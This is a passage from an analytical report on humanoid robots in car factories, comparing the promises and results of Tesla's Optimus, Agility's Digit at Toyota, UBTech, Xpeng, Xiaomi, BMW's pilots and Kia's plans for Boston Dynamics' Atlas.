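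Tesla makes its own humanoid robot, Optimus, and planned to use it first in its car factories. At Tesla's 2024 annual meeting, chief executive Elon Musk showed a video of the robot sorting battery cells into a box. The work had progressed little by January 2026, according to Heise's *Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus is not productive*.

On a call with investors that month, someone asked how many robots were doing production tasks in Tesla's factories and how they had affected output. Musk gave no number, but said that Optimus had done "some basic tasks", that it was not in use "in a material way", and that the robots were there mainly to learn. Tesla retires old versions whenever it develops a new one, so no version had a long working record.

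In October 2026 Tesla announced that it had started making Optimus at its factory in Fremont, California, on a line designed for a million robots a year. Tesla said these were its first robots of production quality (胡, 2026, *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*), but it did not disclose how many it had made or sold (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*).

Musk said Optimus's AI, durability and, above all, hands still needed work. Fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and tough enough for constant use. One of Tesla's aims is to keep a robot from wearing out after a month (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Boston Dynamics faces the same problem with Atlas, whose hands must make hundreds of picks a shift.

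Tesla also lacks training data. To collect it, the company plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise in an "Optimus Academy". Hyundai's training centre has the same purpose, but Tesla's plan implies that a few dozen robots would not collect enough data for open-ended work. Sequencing a known set of parts should need much less data.

### Toyota and the Chinese carmakers

In February 2026, after a pilot of about a year, Toyota's Canadian subsidiary agreed to use seven Digit humanoid robots from Agility Robotics to unload boxes of parts from an automated vehicle at its plant in Woodstock, Ontario. Toyota pays for the robots as a service, which leaves more of the risk with Agility than buying them would.

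The job is simpler than sequencing because a box has a standard shape and Digit does not have to recognise the part inside. Still, Toyota chose to continue after a year's experience, and it has no need to make Agility look good. Its decision is better evidence that a humanoid can be useful in a car plant than any demonstration by a robot's maker.

In China, UBTech has placed its Walker robots with several carmakers. At a Nio factory in early 2024, a Walker checked door locks and seat belts and put a badge on a car. UBTech told the Financial Times in early 2026 that its newer Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes. UBTech has little reason to understate its own product, so 50% is probably a fair upper limit for that model. That is close to the 56% from Spartanburg, although the two figures measure different things.

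The carmaker Xpeng builds a humanoid called Iron. Its chief executive, He Xiaopeng, said in November 2025 that a robot hand lasted only about a month when it tightened screws in the factory. Xpeng decided to start with jobs such as receiving visitors instead. Tightening screws is assembly work, so Xpeng's experience is more of a warning for Hyundai's 2030 target than for the sequencing planned for 2028.

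Xiaomi, a phone company that also makes cars, reported in March 2026 that its humanoid had loaded nuts at a station in its car factory for three hours without human control. The robot kept to the required 76-second cycle and succeeded on both sides of the part 90.2% of the time. At that rate, about 14 of the roughly 142 cycles in three hours would have failed, enough to keep a worker busy beside the robot.

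### Announced dates and what happened

Tesla has missed most of the dates Musk has set for Optimus. In April 2024, he said the robots would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of that year and that other companies would receive them in 2025. Three months later, he postponed useful factory work to 2025 and large-scale production for other companies to 2026, according to Morris (2024).

In January 2025, Musk described an internal Tesla plan for about 10,000 robots that year. Electrek (2025) reported that he doubted Tesla would reach that number but was confident that several thousand would be doing useful things by December. Quartz, citing The Information, later reported that the internal goal was 5,000 and that Tesla had built "hundreds".

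| Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Tesla, April 2024: robots at work in its factories by the end of 2024 | Not in use "in a material way" in January 2026 |
| Tesla, April 2024: deliveries to other companies in 2025 | Expected around the end of 2027 |
| Tesla, January 2025: several thousand robots doing useful work by the end of 2025 | Hundreds built, with little useful work |
| Tesla, January 2026: no significant production until about the end of 2026 | Early production under way in October, output undisclosed |
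| BMW, February 2025: live production "very soon" | Began around March 2025 |
| BMW, early 2026: Leipzig pilot from summer 2026 | Began in June 2026 |

In April 2024, deliveries to outside customers were expected by the end of 2025, at most 20 months away. In October 2026, they were still about 14 months away, so the wait had shortened by only about six months after two and a half years of work.

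Musk has become more cautious. In January 2026 he wrote that early production would be "agonizingly slow" because almost every part and step was new, according to Fortune (2026). The production forecast for 2026 was also much lower than the one for 2025 (Electrek, 2026). By October he expected the Fremont line to need at least another year to reach its full rate of about 20,000 robots a week, because parts of the design were still changing.

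BMW kept to its dates because it promised much less than Tesla. Starting a pilot requires one working robot and a suitable task, and BMW had tested both before it announced the date. Tesla promised thousands of useful robots before showing that one could do a full shift of useful work.

Hyundai's plan has something in common with each. Hyundai held the 2025 Atlas trial in the month it had given, and the 2028 date has not changed since the press first reported it in July 2025. But no deadline for regular work has arrived yet. Like Tesla, Hyundai plans to open a large robot factory before its robot has a long working record. If the first year of sequencing shows that Atlas's hands need redesigning, Hyundai may have to change a production line it has only just built.

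### Are these jobs too simple for a humanoid?

Sceptics can point out that the Spartanburg trial added only two humanoids, doing a simple job, to a body shop with more than 2,000 conventional robots. Figure estimates that its robots walked more than 200 miles, or about 11 metres for each car. BMW's wheeled transport robots already deliver most of the parts on the same factory floor. A wheeled machine with two arms could probably have made the same trip, and BMW's choice of the wheeled AEON for Leipzig suggests that it does not consider feet essential.

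Figure overstates the case when it calls sequencing "structurally infeasible" for fixed automation because parts shift in their containers and the robot also has to pull a heavy cart. Arms with cameras can already pick loose parts from containers, and an automated vehicle can move the cart. The variety of parts is a better argument. Production at Spartanburg uses 34,000 different part numbers, according to Automotive Logistics' *BMW rides the path of logistics automation*, and more than 2,000 people work in logistics there. No factory would build a special machine for each part, so a robot that could learn to handle hundreds of them would have plenty of work.

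BMW's Spartanburg trials have not yet shown that one humanoid can do different jobs. Figure 02 did only one task in its trial, and a different model took on the second task seven months later. The Leipzig pilot is a better test because BMW wants to use the same robot, AEON, in two production areas, with exchangeable hands and tools. If AEON could switch between jobs within a day, without weeks of engineering work for each change, that would support the developers' case.

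The Spartanburg totals don't show how quickly robots improve either. An average of 72 parts an hour could come from a robot that worked at that rate throughout, or from one that started at 15 and improved steadily to the required 129. Steady improvement would be very good news for Hyundai, because it would mean that Atlas could start slowly and reach full speed within a year. Monthly cycle times and intervention counts would show which case is closer to the truth.

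### How Kia's plan differs

Kia's plan belongs to a much larger programme than any of these trials. The group estimates its own demand at 25,000 robots. Together, that many robots would run for 1,250 hours every three minutes, which equals the running time of the whole Spartanburg trial. The group gave its figure after a first test of undisclosed length, while BMW would not say how many robots it would use in future even after completing its trial.

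The planned schedule looks more realistic than the planned scale. BMW took about a year to move a robot from a first test to live production, and Toyota took about as long to go from a pilot to a contract. Hyundai has allowed between 27 and 38 months from the October 2025 trial to the start of regular work at the Metaplant, so it is plausible that a small group of Atlas robots will be sequencing a few kinds of parts there in 2028. The other carmakers' results give much less support for a "full-scale" deployment, if Kia means hundreds of robots working at close to human speed.

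The same applies to West Point in the second half of 2029. BMW took seven months to follow its first trial with a second task at the same plant, and West Point could start as little as seven months after the Metaplant. Kia could install a few robots in that time if they repeat a job they already do well. A year's delay at the Metaplant would probably delay West Point too, because Kia plans to build on the experience gained there.

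BMW can also reject a robot more easily than Kia can. It tests suppliers against set criteria, first in the laboratory and then in the factory, and it can already compare robots from Figure and Hexagon. Mercedes owns only a small stake in Apptronik, whereas Kia has a large indirect stake in Boston Dynamics and its published plan includes no rival to Atlas.

Tesla is the closest match for that arrangement, since it both makes Optimus and is its first customer. Tesla could try the robot in its own factories, but this did not solve the problems with the robot's hands or make Musk's predicted dates more accurate.

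The public also got a better account of the Spartanburg trial because the carmaker and the robot maker had separate owners. When Adcock wrote about a fleet in 2025, a BMW spokesman was free to say that there was one robot, working outside production hours. A Kia spokesperson who corrected Boston Dynamics in the same way would be contradicting a company that Kia partly owns and hopes will rise in value.
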